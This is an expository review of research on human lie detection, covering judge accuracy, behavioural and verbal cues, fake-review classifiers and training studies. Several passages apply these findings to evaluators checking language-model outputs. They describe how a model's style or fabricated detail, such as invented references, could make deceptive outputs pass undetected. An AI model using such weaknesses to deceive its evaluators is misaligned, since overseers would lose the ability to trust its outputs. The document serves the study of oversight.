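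The other part of Levine's explanation has better support. He argues that a combination of 11 behaviours and impressions makes some people much more believable than others, and that how believable they are has little to do with whether they are telling the truth. In experiments he and colleagues published in 2011, judges were more accurate about honest-looking truth-tellers and dishonest-looking liars than about people whose manner did not match their honesty. Levine (2019) says he can reliably produce below-chance accuracy with experiments of this kind.

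The spread in apparent honesty in the table is large enough to have this effect even if judges cannot tell lies from truths at all. Suppose judges believe the average sender 55% of the time, a sender who looks one standard deviation more honest 68% of the time, and a sender who looks one standard deviation less honest 42% of the time. If the honest-looking senders all tell the truth and the dishonest-looking ones all lie, judges correctly judge 68% of the truths and 58% of the lies, or 63% overall. If the two groups swap roles, the same judges are right only 37% of the time.

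Choosing senders this way shows how strong the effect of demeanour can be, but not how often manner and honesty match in ordinary life. An unusual result may therefore come from the choice of senders. The Australian students were right only 45.4% of the time, significantly worse than guessing, and Law and colleagues suggest that the German speakers' manner may have been a poor match for their honesty. Senders who are easy to read could likewise produce the occasional high score that researchers attribute to talented judges.

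### The Wizards Project

The best-known claim that some people are exceptionally good at detecting lies comes from the Wizards Project, run by the psychologists Maureen O'Sullivan and Paul Ekman. They tested about 20,000 people, including Secret Service agents, police officers, lawyers and students, and reported finding about 50 "truth wizards" who could identify deception with at least 80% accuracy.

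Charles Bond, who co-wrote the two meta-analyses, and Ahmet Uysal objected that luck could explain these scores. Someone who tosses a coin for each answer on a ten-statement test has a 5.5% chance of getting at least eight right. Among 20,000 coin-tossers, about 1,090 would reach that score. About 60 of them would reach it again on a second such test, and about three of those would do so on a third. If all 20,000 had the usual 54% accuracy instead, about 14 would pass all three tests. The number of wizards therefore means little without details of how many tests each one passed, how long the tests were and who took them. Critics have also complained that the project never fully published its methods and results.

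O'Sullivan replied that wizards exist but are rare. Bower reports her view that people learn to detect particular kinds of lies through their work. For example, police officers become good at detecting lies about crimes, and some psychotherapists become good at detecting lies about feelings. A test on an unfamiliar kind of lie would miss this skill. But many of the professionals in Bond and DePaulo's data judged statements relevant to their jobs, and experienced judges still had no advantage.

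A separate search by Gary Bond, reported in *Deception Detection Expertise* (2008), gives O'Sullivan some support. Bond showed videotaped statements by paroled felons to 112 law enforcement officers and 122 students. He identified two experts, both correctional officers, who were over 80% accurate in the first assessment. He planned two assessments with four tests in all, which guards against luck better than relying on a single high score. Even if both officers are gifted, they make up less than 1% of the people he tested.

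Wright and colleagues also found signs of skill among ordinary adults. In groups of five or six, 51 people took turns arguing for 20 seconds for an opinion they did or did not hold, while the others judged whether they were lying. The most credible sender and the most accurate judge each won £50. Better liars tended to be better at catching lies, with a correlation of 0.35, but with so few participants the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.08 to 0.57. Judges' accuracy had a standard deviation of 8.7 points, compared with the 6 to 8 points that luck alone would produce over the 40 to 80 verdicts that most of them gave. The difference could reflect some skill, but that is hard to reconcile with the much larger dataset in which judges explained almost none of the variation in accuracy.

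### Choosing evaluators and judging a single model

An organisation that gave applicants a lie-detection test and hired the best scorers would gain very little. The best Australian student scored 75%, about 30 points above the group's average. With a reliability of 0.15, the best estimate of that student's real advantage is 0.15 × 30, or 4.5 points. The best German speaker scored 83%, about 27 points above average, but with a reliability of 0.03 the estimated advantage is less than one point. Selecting strict judges is more realistic, since judges do differ in how readily they believe people, but strict judges would also make more false accusations.

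The sender's manner may matter much more when the sender is a language model. A laboratory judge usually sees many senders, some of whom look honest and some of whom do not, so the errors that demeanour causes partly balance out. An evaluator working on one language model judges the same sender hundreds of times. The model's developers shape its style in training, and if that style makes it seem honest, every verdict shifts towards "true". Adding more evaluators would not correct this, because they would all be judging a model with the same style.

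Suppose two models each produce 20 deceptive outputs in every 1,000. Evaluators judge the first as they judge an average human sender, and again flag about 391 outputs, 9 of them correctly. The second model's style seems more honest, so evaluators believe 13 percentage points more of its outputs, whether honest or deceptive. That is one standard deviation in how honest human senders appear, but judges could see or hear most of those senders, and written styles may differ by more or less. The hit rate falls to 0.34 and the false-alarm rate to 0.26, so evaluators flag about 262 of the second model's outputs, including 7 of the deceptive ones. A developer who compared the models by number of flags would conclude that the second was more honest, although both deceived equally often.

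## Cues to lying in behaviour and in written text

Judges tend to believe people who seem honest, whether or not they are. Psychologists have proposed two explanations for the resulting mistakes. Judges may rely on the wrong cues, such as a lack of eye contact. Or they may rely on roughly the right cues, which still often mislead them because lies and truths differ so little. An organisation could correct the first problem by telling its evaluators what to look for. If the second explanation is right, that would achieve little, and the evaluators would need another source of information.

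### How much liars and truth-tellers differ

Many theories of lie detection assume that lying feels different from telling the truth and that the difference shows in behaviour. In Ekman's theory, strong emotions such as the fear of being caught show in a liar's face and voice. Later theories also attributed cues to the mental effort of making up a story and to liars' attempts to control their behaviour.

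*Cues to Deception* (DePaulo et al., 2003) combined 1,338 estimates of how 158 cues differ between lies and truths. Most of the cues were unrelated to lying, and most of the others were only weakly related to it. Liars were somewhat less forthcoming and more tense, and their stories were less convincing. Their stories also had fewer ordinary imperfections and less unusual content.

The effect size d for a cue is the difference between the cue's average in lies and its average in truths, divided by its standard deviation. *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research* (Levine, 2018) lists the cues from this meta-analysis that at least ten studies had examined. The largest effects were for giving fewer details and for sounding uncertain, each with a d of 0.30. Someone who measured either cue without error and chose the best cutoff would be right about 56% of the time if half the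 statements were lies. Eye contact had a d of 0.01 across 32 studies, and smiling had a d of 0.00 across 27.

### The lens model

These results show that the cues are weak, but they don't show whether judges use them well. In *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, Hartwig and Bond (2011) examined both questions with the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed to study how people judge things they cannot observe directly. Brunswik pictured the cues as a lens through which the judge sees the fact, as when a doctor estimates from symptoms whether a patient has cancer.

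In the model, a cue's validity is its correlation with lying, and its utilisation is its correlation with judges' belief that the sender is lying. If the two are similar across many cues, judges are relying on the right ones. Hartwig and Bond took the validities from DePaulo and colleagues' data and calculated the utilisations from 18,837 people's judgments of 153 groups of senders. The table gives some of their results. A negative number means that liars, or people judged to be lying, show less of the cue.

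| Cue | Correlation with lying | Correlation with judges' suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of detail | −0.20 | −0.37 |
| Plausibility | −0.11 | −0.47 |
| Sounding uncertain | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| Seeming nervous | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| High-pitched voice | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Avoiding eye contact | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Smiling | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Seeming competent | −0.02 | −0.59 |

Judges tend to rely more on the cues that are more strongly related to lying. Across the 57 cues with enough data on both measures, validity (a cue's correlation with lying) and utilisation (its correlation with judges' suspicion) correlated at 0.59. In 25 groups of senders for which the same researchers had measured both, the correlation was 0.72. The two measures differed mainly in size, with the average cue having a correlation of 0.25 with suspicion but only 0.09 with lying. After Hartwig and Bond scaled the utilisations down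 to allow for this, arm movements were the only cue whose validity and utilisation still differed significantly.

The cues people say they use to detect lies differ from those that influence their judgments. In a survey of 58 countries, the belief that liars avoid eye contact was the most common one in 51 of them. Yet 30 of the 66 cues that Hartwig and Bond examined influenced actual judgments more than avoiding eye contact did. People seem to repeat a stereotype when asked how they detect lies, but rely mostly on other cues, such as whether the story is plausible.

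Plausibility and competence are hardly cues at all, because they are impressions that observers form. An observer who finds a story implausible has already come close to calling it a lie, so a high correlation between the two judgments is weak evidence of what prompted them. Competence may also be an exception to the view that judges use the right cues, because it had the strongest relation to their suspicion and almost none to lying. But only three studies, with 90 senders in total, had compared the competence of liars and truth-tellers.

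### Combining the cues into accuracy

Judges may use several cues at once, so Hartwig and Bond also looked at studies that had combined them. A researcher can use all the measured cues to predict who is lying, and use the same cues to predict whom the judges will suspect. If the errors in the two predictions are unrelated, then

accuracy = predictability of lying × predictability of judgments × match

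Accuracy here is the correlation between lying and judges' suspicion. The match is the correlation between the two sets of predictions, and would be 1 if judges gave every cue the right relative weight. The values were

0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

The main limit on accuracy is how weakly the cues reveal lying (0.36). If judges weighted the cues perfectly, the match would rise to 1, but accuracy would rise only to about 0.23. If the cues instead predicted lying as well as cues predict the facts in other kinds of judgment (0.80 on average), accuracy would rise to about 0.47 without any improvement in the judges.

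Hartwig and Bond calculated the match of 0.93 by dividing 0.21 by the other two numbers, which came from different sets of studies. The match would be lower if the errors in the two predictions were correlated, for example because judges noticed a real sign of lying that the researchers had not recorded. Using error correlations typical of other fields, they estimated a match between 0.73 and 0.86. Even with a match of 0.73, perfect weighting would raise accuracy only from 0.21 to about 0.27.

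The formula also makes individual judges look more consistent than they are, because researchers usually averaged many people's verdicts on a sender before relating them to the cues. Averaging removes much of the inconsistency between verdicts. The hit rate of 0.47 and false-alarm rate of 0.39 from the 2006 meta-analysis imply a correlation of only about 0.08 between a single verdict and the truth. An individual could therefore improve by using a good cue more consistently, and Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, argue for relying on the single best one. The quality of that cue limits the improvement. Weak cues, which judges cannot fix by taking more care, remain the better explanation for low accuracy.

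### Why combined cues can be right 68% of the time

*Lie Detection from Multiple Cues* (Hartwig and Bond, 2014) reported more encouraging results from 144 samples in which researchers had used a statistical equation to predict lying from two or more cues. The average correlation between the predictions and actual lying was 0.52. This figure is too high because the researchers tested each equation on the same statements they had used to fit it. Hartwig and Bond estimated that the correlation would fall to 0.42 with new statements, which corresponds to 67.86% accuracy.

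This is partly because several weak cues together contain more information than one. If cues are independent and equally variable, their effects combine as follows.

combined d = √(d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + …)

Ten independent cues, each with a d of 0.30, would give a combined d of √(10 × 0.09), or 0.95, enough for 68% accuracy. But real cues overlap, since someone who sounds uncertain will often seem nervous too. Studies that used more cues did not predict lying any better. The strongest cue in each study had an average correlation with lying of 0.43, equivalent to a d of 0.95, so it accounted for most of the predictive power by itself.

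No cue with a reasonable amount of research behind it has an average effect close to 0.95. The two findings are compatible because the strongest cue changes from study to study. Some of the strongest cue's apparent strength is also due to chance. In an average study, with about 64 senders and 11 cues, the strongest cue would typically show a correlation of about 0.23 even if none of the cues were related to lying. That is roughly half of the observed 0.43, so chance does not explain all of it.

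Levine thinks the rest consists of real differences that apply only to particular people in particular situations. He and his colleagues measured the cues in recordings of two people who each told four truths and four lies. Three of the four cues that earlier research had linked to lying differed significantly between the lies and the truths, but in the opposite direction from the one expected. The largest difference between lies and truths was 0.35 standard deviations, while the two speakers differed from each other by as much as 2.72. An equation fitted to these recordings could do well on them but give wrong answers about a third speaker.

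Hartwig and Bond's estimate for new statements does not remove this problem, because it depends on the new statements coming from similar people in a similar situation. The psychologist Leanne ten Brinke's experience shows how much that can matter. According to UBC Magazine's *Why spotting a liar can be harder than you think*, she and her colleagues had identified a combination of signs, including a raised eyebrow, a smile, fewer words and more tentative language, that was 90% accurate at distinguishing honest from deceptive public appeals, some of them by murderers. The combination did not work when she tried it on new cases.

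A judge therefore has a harder task than the statistician who fits the equations. The statistician already knows which statements are lies and can look for whatever distinguishes them, but the judge has to decide in advance what to look for. Hartwig and Bond make the same point, noting that the statistical method requires many lies and truths told in similar situations, with ground truth for all of them. An organisation that tests one language model on one kind of task could meet this requirement more easily than a police force could, if it had some other way of establishing which outputs were deceptive.

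### Motivation and the pressure on honest people

Evidence is mixed on whether liars show stronger cues when more is at stake, as critics of laboratory research expect. DePaulo and colleagues found that cues were more pronounced when people were motivated to succeed, especially when their identity was at stake rather than money. In Hartwig and Bond's 2014 data, however, lies were about equally predictable whether senders were highly motivated (a correlation of 0.55) or had no special motivation (0.54). Most of the highly motivated lies were attempts to cover up a crime.

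Both results could be correct. High stakes may strengthen some cues and weaken others, leaving the total about the same. Only 16 of the 144 samples involved high motivation, so a modest effect could also have gone unnoticed. Hartwig and Bond prefer the psychologist Aldert Vrij's explanation, that a stressful situation affects liars and truth-tellers alike. Bond and DePaulo suggested something similar about people who fear being disbelieved.

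Levine complains that theories about cues are too easy to protect from results like these. If liars in an experiment show no signs of strong emotion, a supporter of Ekman's theory can reply that the stakes were too low. Without an independent standard for how high the stakes have to be, no experiment could count against the theory.

### Whether published effects are too large

Even the modest averages may be too high. In a 1981 meta-analysis, vocal pitch had an effect size (d) of 2.26, which would make it an excellent cue to lying. By 2003 the figure was 0.21. The effect for pupil dilation fell from 1.49 to 0.39 over the same period. Levine found a similar pattern across cues, where the most studied cues tended to have the smallest effects.

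Luke (2019), in *Lessons From Pinocchio*, attributes much of this to publication bias, small studies and having few estimates for many cues. He used simulations to show how these can inflate an average. Suppose a cue has a true d of 0.10 and researchers test it on 20 liars and 20 truth-tellers. A result has to reach a d of about 0.64 to be statistically significant in a study of that size. If journals publish only the significant results, every published estimate will be at least six times too large, and averaging them will not correct the error.

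Hartwig and Bond's 2014 data give some reason to doubt that publication bias fully explains the findings. About a quarter of the documents they collected were unpublished, and lies were just as predictable in those as in the published ones. But they analysed combinations of cues, while Luke is concerned with the size of individual effects. A researcher who measures ten cues can almost always report that something distinguished the liars, even if it differs from what distinguished them in the previous study.

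Researchers still take some cues seriously. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026) reports that amount of detail was the most widely accepted cue in a survey of deception researchers that Luke and colleagues published in 2025. The respondents had a low opinion of Ekman's idea that emotions leak out. Levine, otherwise one of the strongest critics of cues, agrees on his website that amount of detail is probably the best documented of them.

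### Transcripts, sound and video

Readers can find the most trusted cue in a transcript. This fits the earlier finding that judges do only slightly better than chance with silent video, but do better, and about equally well, with a transcript, an audio recording or a video with sound.

Words have no such advantage in the statistical equations. In Hartwig and Bond's 2014 data, lies told face to face were about as predictable as others, with correlations of 0.53 and 0.51. The proportion of cues that were visible, vocal or verbal also made no significant difference. This is probably because the equations could use whatever movements happened to distinguish the liars in a particular study, while people watching a silent video could not know which movements those were.

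A liar's motivation may affect which medium is best for detecting the lie. DePaulo, Lanier and Davis reported in 1983 that motivated liars were easier to catch than unmotivated ones when judges could observe their nonverbal behaviour, but harder to catch when judges had only the words. DePaulo, Stone and Lassiter reported a similar pattern in 1985, using other kinds of motivation. Motivated liars may choose their words more carefully while losing some control of their manner. If so, written lies are hardest to detect when the writer has most reason to deceive. The later meta-analyses found little effect of motivation overall, but opposite effects in different media could cancel out in an average.

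Motivated senders tended to look less honest even when telling the truth, most clearly when judges could see them. People reading a transcript avoid the error of mistaking a nervous face for a guilty one, but a confident style or a well-organised answer can still influence their judgement.

### The reasoning behind verbal cues

Most verbal cues come from ideas about what is difficult or risky for a liar. The simplest cue is the amount of detail. A person who was at a party can remember who was there and what they talked about, while someone who stayed at home has to make this up and then remember it. A listener might also later discover that an invented detail is false. It is hard to decide how much detail is enough, since some people talk more than others, and a truthful answer may be short because little happened.

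Reality monitoring concerns the kind of detail in an account. The name comes from research on how people distinguish memories of real events from memories of imagined ones. Memories of real events tend to include more sights, sounds and other sensations, and more about when and where things happened, so a lie that comes from imagination should contain less of this. DePaulo and colleagues' data support the idea, though with few samples. Lying correlated at −0.24 with sensory information (four samples) and at −0.23 with placing events in time and space (six samples).

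A liar can defeat reality monitoring by describing something that really happened. For example, a man who needs an alibi for Tuesday can describe Monday's dinner in full and say it took place on Tuesday. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, cite evidence that people draw on similar past experiences when they lie, and that everyday lies are often part of a mostly true account.

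Psychologists developed criteria-based content analysis to assess children's testimony about sexual abuse. A trained coder checks a transcript for features that are thought to come from real experience, such as reported conversations, unusual details, and imperfections like correcting oneself or admitting to having forgotten something. Liars may hide these imperfections because they worry about looking suspicious, while truth-tellers have no particular reason to. DePaulo and colleagues' finding that lies contain fewer ordinary imperfections fits this reasoning.

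The verifiability approach, which Galit Nahari and colleagues introduced in 2014, assumes that liars face a dilemma. They want to give details, because detailed stories are more convincing, but they don't want anyone to check them. They should therefore prefer details that nobody can confirm. An honest suspect might mention paying by card at a café and meeting a named friend there, while a guilty one might describe a long walk alone. The coder counts the details that someone could check in principle. Actually checking those details gives an evaluator evidence that, unlike the count, can settle whether the suspect lied.

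Vrij and colleagues have also proposed counting complications, which are details that make an account more complicated than it had to be. A traveller might mention waiting for a friend at the wrong station entrance. Liars are thought to leave such details out because a simple story is easier to invent and repeat.

Software can count categories of words without a human coder. Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, for example, compares each word in a text with lists of categories such as pronouns, emotion words and sensory words. Researchers expected liars to say "I" less often because they wanted to distance themselves from the lie, and to use more negative words because they felt guilty or anxious. There is little support for the first expectation. References to oneself had a correlation of −0.01 with lying across 12 samples in DePaulo and colleagues' data. Counting words also discards their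 meaning, so "I saw nothing" adds to the count of sensory words even though it contains no sensory detail.

Effect sizes for these methods are easier to compare as percentages. For equal numbers of lies and truths, Loconte and colleagues convert Hedges' g, a version of d with a correction for small samples, using the formula

accuracy = Φ(g ÷ 2)

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal curve that lies below a value. The table uses the same formula for amount of detail. The figure for word categories comes from earlier meta-analytic work on computer-coded language, the subject of a 2015 meta-analysis by Hauch and colleagues.

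| Method | Effect size | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Word categories, taken singly | g = 0.26 | 55.2% |
| Amount of detail | d = 0.30 | 56.0% |
| Verifiable details | g = 0.49 | 59.7% |
| Reality monitoring | | about 70% |
| Criteria-based content analysis | | about 70% |

The last two methods do better partly because they combine many features of a statement, while each of the others uses one. They also need a trained person to code every transcript, and someone has to choose the cutoff score below which a statement counts as a lie. A cutoff that works for students describing a film may be wrong for witnesses describing a robbery. The percentages are best read as what careful coding can achieve on a familiar kind of statement, and an evaluator who reads an answer once is unlikely to match them. All the methods depend on what human liars find difficult, which may be easy for a language model.

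### Fake hotel reviews

One well-known study of written text produced impressive results that are hard to interpret. In *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, Ott and colleagues (2011) collected 400 five-star TripAdvisor reviews of 20 Chicago hotels and treated them as truthful. They then paid online workers to write 400 fake ones. The workers had to imagine that they worked in the hotel's marketing department and that their boss wanted a positive review that sounded like a customer's.

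Three students read 160 of the reviews and tried to pick out the fakes. They were right about 53% to 62% of the time, much like judges in other lie-detection experiments. Ott and colleagues also trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones. Using word categories alone, it was right about 77% of the time. When it also used individual words and pairs of adjacent words, it was right nearly 90% of the time on reviews of hotels that were not in its training examples.

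The classifier learned, among other things, that genuine reviews contained more words about the room and its surroundings, such as "bathroom" and "location". Fake reviews contained more words about why the writer was travelling and with whom, such as "vacation" and "husband". Reality monitoring predicts something similar, because a person who has never seen the room has no memory of it to describe.

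But the two sets of writers differed in more than honesty. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor users who had presumably stayed at the hotels and had chosen to write about them. The fake reviews came from paid workers who all followed the same instructions. A classifier could score well by learning to distinguish guests from people who had never visited, or TripAdvisor users from paid workers. Testing on new hotels does not rule this out, because the writers differ in the same ways for every hotel.

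A better test would ask hotel guests to write one honest and one dishonest review of their stay. A guest who hated the hotel could praise it while describing the bathroom accurately. If the classifier accepted that review as genuine, it would have learned to recognise when a reviewer had not stayed at the hotel, which is useful against one kind of fake review but is not the same as recognising a lie. The test would also avoid having to assume that everyone on TripAdvisor was telling the truth.

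Many other studies have the same problem. Loconte and colleagues found that 120 of the 289 reports in their review of automated lie detection used fake reviews, and that only 36 used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify. After adjusting for other differences between studies, they estimate that accuracy falls from about 81% to 76% when researchers test a classifier on a separate dataset instead of on held-back parts of the original one. Even 76% may be too high, since a second collection of reviews can share the peculiarities of the first. Language models with no special training on the hotel reviews did much worse than Ott and colleagues' classifier. Markowitz and Levine cite a 2025 study by Miah and colleagues in which models such as GPT-4o scored only slightly above chance on these reviews.

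## Training people to detect lies

Cues to lying are so weak that a course in lie detection has little to teach, but such courses sell well. Levine lists books by former CIA agents, online tests, and seminars by John E. Reid and Associates, which trains thousands of American law enforcement professionals every year. An organisation that employs people to check a language model's answers could send them on a similar course, but whether that would help depends on what the training changes.

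### Knowledge, discrimination and suspicion

A course can teach people which cues are related to lying without making them better judges, because they may still overlook the cues or give them the wrong weight. If trained people catch more lies, it may only be because they have become more willing to call statements lies.

Suppose average laboratory judges take one of two courses and then judge 100 lies and 100 truths. One course only makes them more suspicious, moving their criterion from 0.18 to −0.18. The other keeps their criterion at 0.18 but raises their d′ from 0.20 to 0.50.

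| | Lies caught | Truths called lies | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No course | 47 | 39 | 54% |
| More suspicion | 61 | 53 | 54% |
| Better discrimination | 53 | 33 | 60% |

People who take the course in suspicion catch 14 more lies, but only because they make more accusations. On a test made up only of lies, they would score higher than people who took the course that improved discrimination. If 20 of 1,000 outputs from a language model were deceptive, the more suspicious evaluators would catch about 12 of them and wrongly flag about 520 honest outputs. Evaluators with better discrimination would catch about 11 and wrongly flag about 325.

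### The meta-analyses of training

*Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016) combines 30 experiments from 1981 to 2011 that compared trained judges with an untrained control group. The experiments had 3,614 participants, most of them students. Training improved overall accuracy by about a third of a standard deviation (g = 0.33).

The judges assessed about 20 statements in the average experiment. With that many statements, chance alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, so a g of 0.33 means a gain of roughly 4 points. Levine also puts the gain at 4 or 5 points, which is about the difference between 11 and 12 correct answers out of 20.

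Two earlier meta-analyses found larger effects. In 2003, Frank and Feeley reported d = 0.41 from 11 published studies, and in 2012, Driskell reported 0.50 from 16. Hauch and colleagues think both estimates are too high. Many experiments train several groups and compare each with the same control group, and the earlier analyses treated these comparisons as independent. They also left out a lot of research. Thirteen experiments missing from Driskell's analysis had an average effect of only 0.08, which was not statistically significant. Among the studies Hauch and colleagues collected, the effect was 0.37 in published studies and 0.20 in unpublished ones.

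Only 11 of the 30 experiments reported accuracy on lies and truths separately. In those, training improved accuracy on lies (g = 0.42) but not on truths (g = 0.06). Levine suspects that training mostly makes people cynical. In earlier research he cites, accuracy on lies rose from 49% to 55% with training, while accuracy on truths fell from 58% to 56%.

Those percentages imply that d′ rose from about 0.18 to 0.28 and the criterion fell from about 0.11 to 0.01. If only the criterion had changed, the trained judges would have caught 53% of the lies and wrongly accused 46% of the truth-tellers. They actually caught 55% and wrongly accused 44%. So about two thirds of the increase in lies caught came from greater suspicion, as Levine argues, and the rest came from slightly better discrimination.

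### Which kinds of training work

Hauch and colleagues found the largest effect for training in verbal content, such as the criteria that trained coders look for in a transcript.

| What the course taught | Experiments | Effect on overall accuracy (g) |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback on each verdict | 4 | 0.19 |
| Behaviour and voice | 10 | 0.28 |
| A combination | 9 | 0.34 |
| Verbal content | 7 | 0.65 |

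Feedback alone probably does little because people who learn that a verdict was wrong still don't know which cue misled them. One unusually successful experiment accounts for much of the average effect of feedback alone, and without it that effect is not significant. Three experiments that combined feedback with lessons on behaviour had larger effects, from 0.49 to 1.50, but they differ too much to give a useful average. Some courses on behaviour told people to look for an increase in a movement that later meta-analyses found liars make less often.

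The advantage of verbal training is harder to interpret than it appears from the table, because most of the verbal courses taught signs of truthfulness, while the other courses taught signs of lying. In 2009, Masip and colleagues tested the effect of this difference by giving people fake training in cues that had nothing to do with honesty. People who thought they had learned signs of truth said "true" more often, and people who thought they had learned signs of lying said "lie" more often.

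Hauch and colleagues warn that verbal courses may owe part of their success to making trainees more likely to answer "true". In the four experiments on courses about truthfulness that reported separate figures for truths and lies, accuracy rose by 0.78 on truths and by 0.25 on lies. A shift towards "true" alone would have lowered accuracy on lies, so the courses probably taught some real skill, although four experiments are not many.

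Courses of 20 minutes or less had no effect on average, while those of 21 to 60 minutes had an effect of 0.39. Courses with written instructions had effects of about 0.45, while those with only a lecture or video had none, perhaps because people could not go back over the material. Practice examples made no difference. These comparisons are only suggestive, since courses of different lengths also differed in what they taught and who took them.

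Commercial methods have had mixed results. Training in the Reid Technique, which the Reid company teaches to police, greatly improved accuracy in one experiment (g = 1.26) and reduced it in another (g = −0.67). The first experiment used interviews with suspects in real theft cases, and the second used interviews after a staged crime.

### Bogus training

An untrained control group may be the wrong comparison, because people in any course learn to watch closely and expect lies. In experiments published in 2005, Levine and his colleagues taught some participants cues that research had linked to lying, taught others cues that research had found useless, and gave a third group no training. If the content of a course matters, the first group should detect lies more accurately than the second.

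In the first experiment, the group with bogus training was the most accurate and the group with valid training was the least accurate. For the two speakers in the recordings, most of the supposedly valid cues indicated the opposite of what the judges had been taught. In the last experiment, the researchers taught cues that distinguished the lies from the truths in those same recordings. Untrained judges were right 50% of the time, judges with bogus training 56%, and judges with valid training 58%. Both kinds of training made judges call many more statements lies (d = 0.81).

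Suspicion alone would hardly have changed overall accuracy in this test, because half of the statements were lies. Levine and colleagues had suspected that any training might lead people to think more critically about what they hear, and the gain from bogus training fits this. But the gain did not appear consistently across their experiments. Hauch and colleagues combined five experiments with bogus training or false feedback and found an average effect of 0.15, which was not significant. The average falls to 0.03 without Levine and colleagues' last experiment.

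Bogus training is therefore not a reliable way to improve accuracy, but it is a useful control. Without it, the valid cues would have appeared to raise accuracy by 8 points in the last experiment, but judges who learned useless cues gained 6. The result for valid training is also discouraging. Judges reached only 58%, even though they had learned cues taken from the same statements they were about to assess, which nobody could do with new statements.

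### Judging only the amount of detail

Many courses teach people to look for a large number of cues. A $900 million American programme for airport security staff used 92. Köhnken trained police officers in 1987 and found them no more accurate than untrained officers. He thought he might have overloaded the trainees with cues.

Verschuere and colleagues tried the opposite in nine experiments, telling judges to consider only how detailed a statement was. In most of the experiments, the statements came from students describing what they had just been doing on campus. Some told the truth, while others had just staged the theft of an exam and pretended to have been there for ordinary reasons.

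In two of the experiments, with 338 online participants in total, some judges rated how truthful each written statement was and could use any cue they liked. Others rated only how detailed it was, without knowing that the study was about lying. Verschuere and colleagues averaged the ratings of each statement and used a cutoff from the other experiment to classify it as a lie or a truth. They classified 65% to 67% of the statements correctly using the detail ratings, compared with 50% to 52% using the truthfulness ratings. Because these figures are based on ratings averaged over many people, they overstate what one person would achieve with the rule.

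Another experiment tested individual judges in live interviews. Four interviewers questioned 44 students, rated the detail of each account from 0 to 10, and believed anyone who scored 6 or more. They correctly classified 91% of the truthful accounts, 67% of the deceptive ones, and 79% overall. Because there were only 44 interviews, the 95% confidence interval for overall accuracy is wide, from about 65% to 89%. The experiment also had no comparison group of interviewers who judged without the rule.

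In the last two experiments, judges rated either detail alone or detail and three other cues, including emotion and unexpected complications, before giving a verdict. Judges who rated only detail were more accurate in both experiments, at 58.9% versus 54.3% with 99 judges and 66.4% versus 59.1% with 382 judges. In the larger experiment, however, they also had the cutoff of 6, while the other judges had to decide for themselves how to turn their ratings into a verdict.

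This difference seems to matter. Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025), in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, repeated the comparison with 549 people. Judges who rated detail and used the cutoff were right 67% of the time, compared with 64.2% for judges who rated four cues. Zickfeld and Elbæk call this a successful replication, but the data are only 1.23 times as likely if the rule has an advantage as if it has none, which is almost no evidence either way. Judges who rated detail without a cutoff scored 62.4%, slightly worse than those who rated four cues. A fixed cutoff may therefore help as much as limiting people to one cue. A fairer test would give the four-cue group a cutoff too, such as a minimum total score.

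The detail rule's advantage over unguided judgment has held up better. Lob, Chakir and colleagues (2024), in *Does (Biasing) Nonverbal Information Deteriorate the Accuracy of the Take-the-Best Heuristic*, found it in all three of their experiments, which had 109, 88 and 144 participants. The rule worked with video as well as text. But when truth-tellers looked away and liars kept eye contact, this behaviour still influenced people who were supposed to judge only detail. Verschuere was one of the researchers, so this is not an independent replication.

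### Why one cue can beat several

The success of the rule seems to conflict with the earlier finding that several weak cues together contain more information than one. But that calculation assumes that each cue receives the weight it deserves. A statistical equation can give a useless cue no weight at all, while a person who has to consider it may give it as much weight as a good one. If a judge gives equal weight to k independent, equally variable cues, the result is

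combined d = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ) ÷ √k

In one of Verschuere and colleagues' experiments, trained coders counted an average of 38 details in truthful transcripts and 26 in deceptive ones, an effect size (d) of 0.96. Someone who judged detail as well as the coders and chose the best cutoff would be right 68% of the time. If they also gave three useless cues the same weight as detail, the combined d would fall to 0.96 ÷ √4, or 0.48, and accuracy would fall to 59%, because each useless cue adds variation unrelated to lying.

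People can also make poor use of several good cues. Verschuere and colleagues cite a study in which participants rated 11 cues before giving a verdict. They correctly noticed that the truthful statements were more detailed, but their verdicts were no better than chance.

A single rule works only if its cue is good. When 171 people watched the same 12 videos, ratings of detail distinguished lies from truths far better than ratings of how much the speaker looked away. Detail is an unusually good cue in these experiments. Lob and colleagues cite a meta-analytic estimate of d = 0.94 for people giving an alibi, about three times the average across all kinds of lies. Judging by detail suits questions about a recent event that an honest person remembers well and is willing to describe. Verschuere and colleagues add that their liars were following instructions, and that people with more at stake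 might deliberately add details.

### Detail in a language model's answers

A language model can add detail without the effort and risk a human liar faces. A model that makes up a journal article can supply authors, a year, a volume and page numbers as easily as a title. An evaluator who followed the rule of trusting detailed statements would probably believe the reference. The same evaluator might reject a model's honest answer that it found no source, because that answer is short and contains few details.

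Suppose 90% of a model's honest outputs and 90% of its deceptive ones score at least 6 for detail. In a set of 1,000 outputs with 20 deceptions, an evaluator who approves every output that scores at least 6 would approve 18 of the deceptive outputs and flag the other two, along with 98 honest ones. Only 2% of the flagged outputs would be deceptive, about what the evaluator would get by picking 100 outputs at random. If the deceptive outputs were more detailed than the honest ones, the rule would do worse than chance.

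An organisation could test whether detail helps distinguish honest AI outputs from deceptive ones by having its evaluators rate the detail of outputs it already knows to be honest or deceptive. Any difference might be specific to one model or kind of task, just as the cues in Levine and colleagues' recordings were specific to two speakers. The organisation would therefore have to repeat the test on other models and tasks before teaching evaluators to use detail as a cue.

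The experiments on training and on the detail rule all used human senders, so they are only indirect evidence about whether training would help people catch deceptive AI text. A direct test would compare evaluators given real training, bogus training, a simple warning or nothing. It would use outputs from models not used in the training, and count missed deceptions and false accusations separately.

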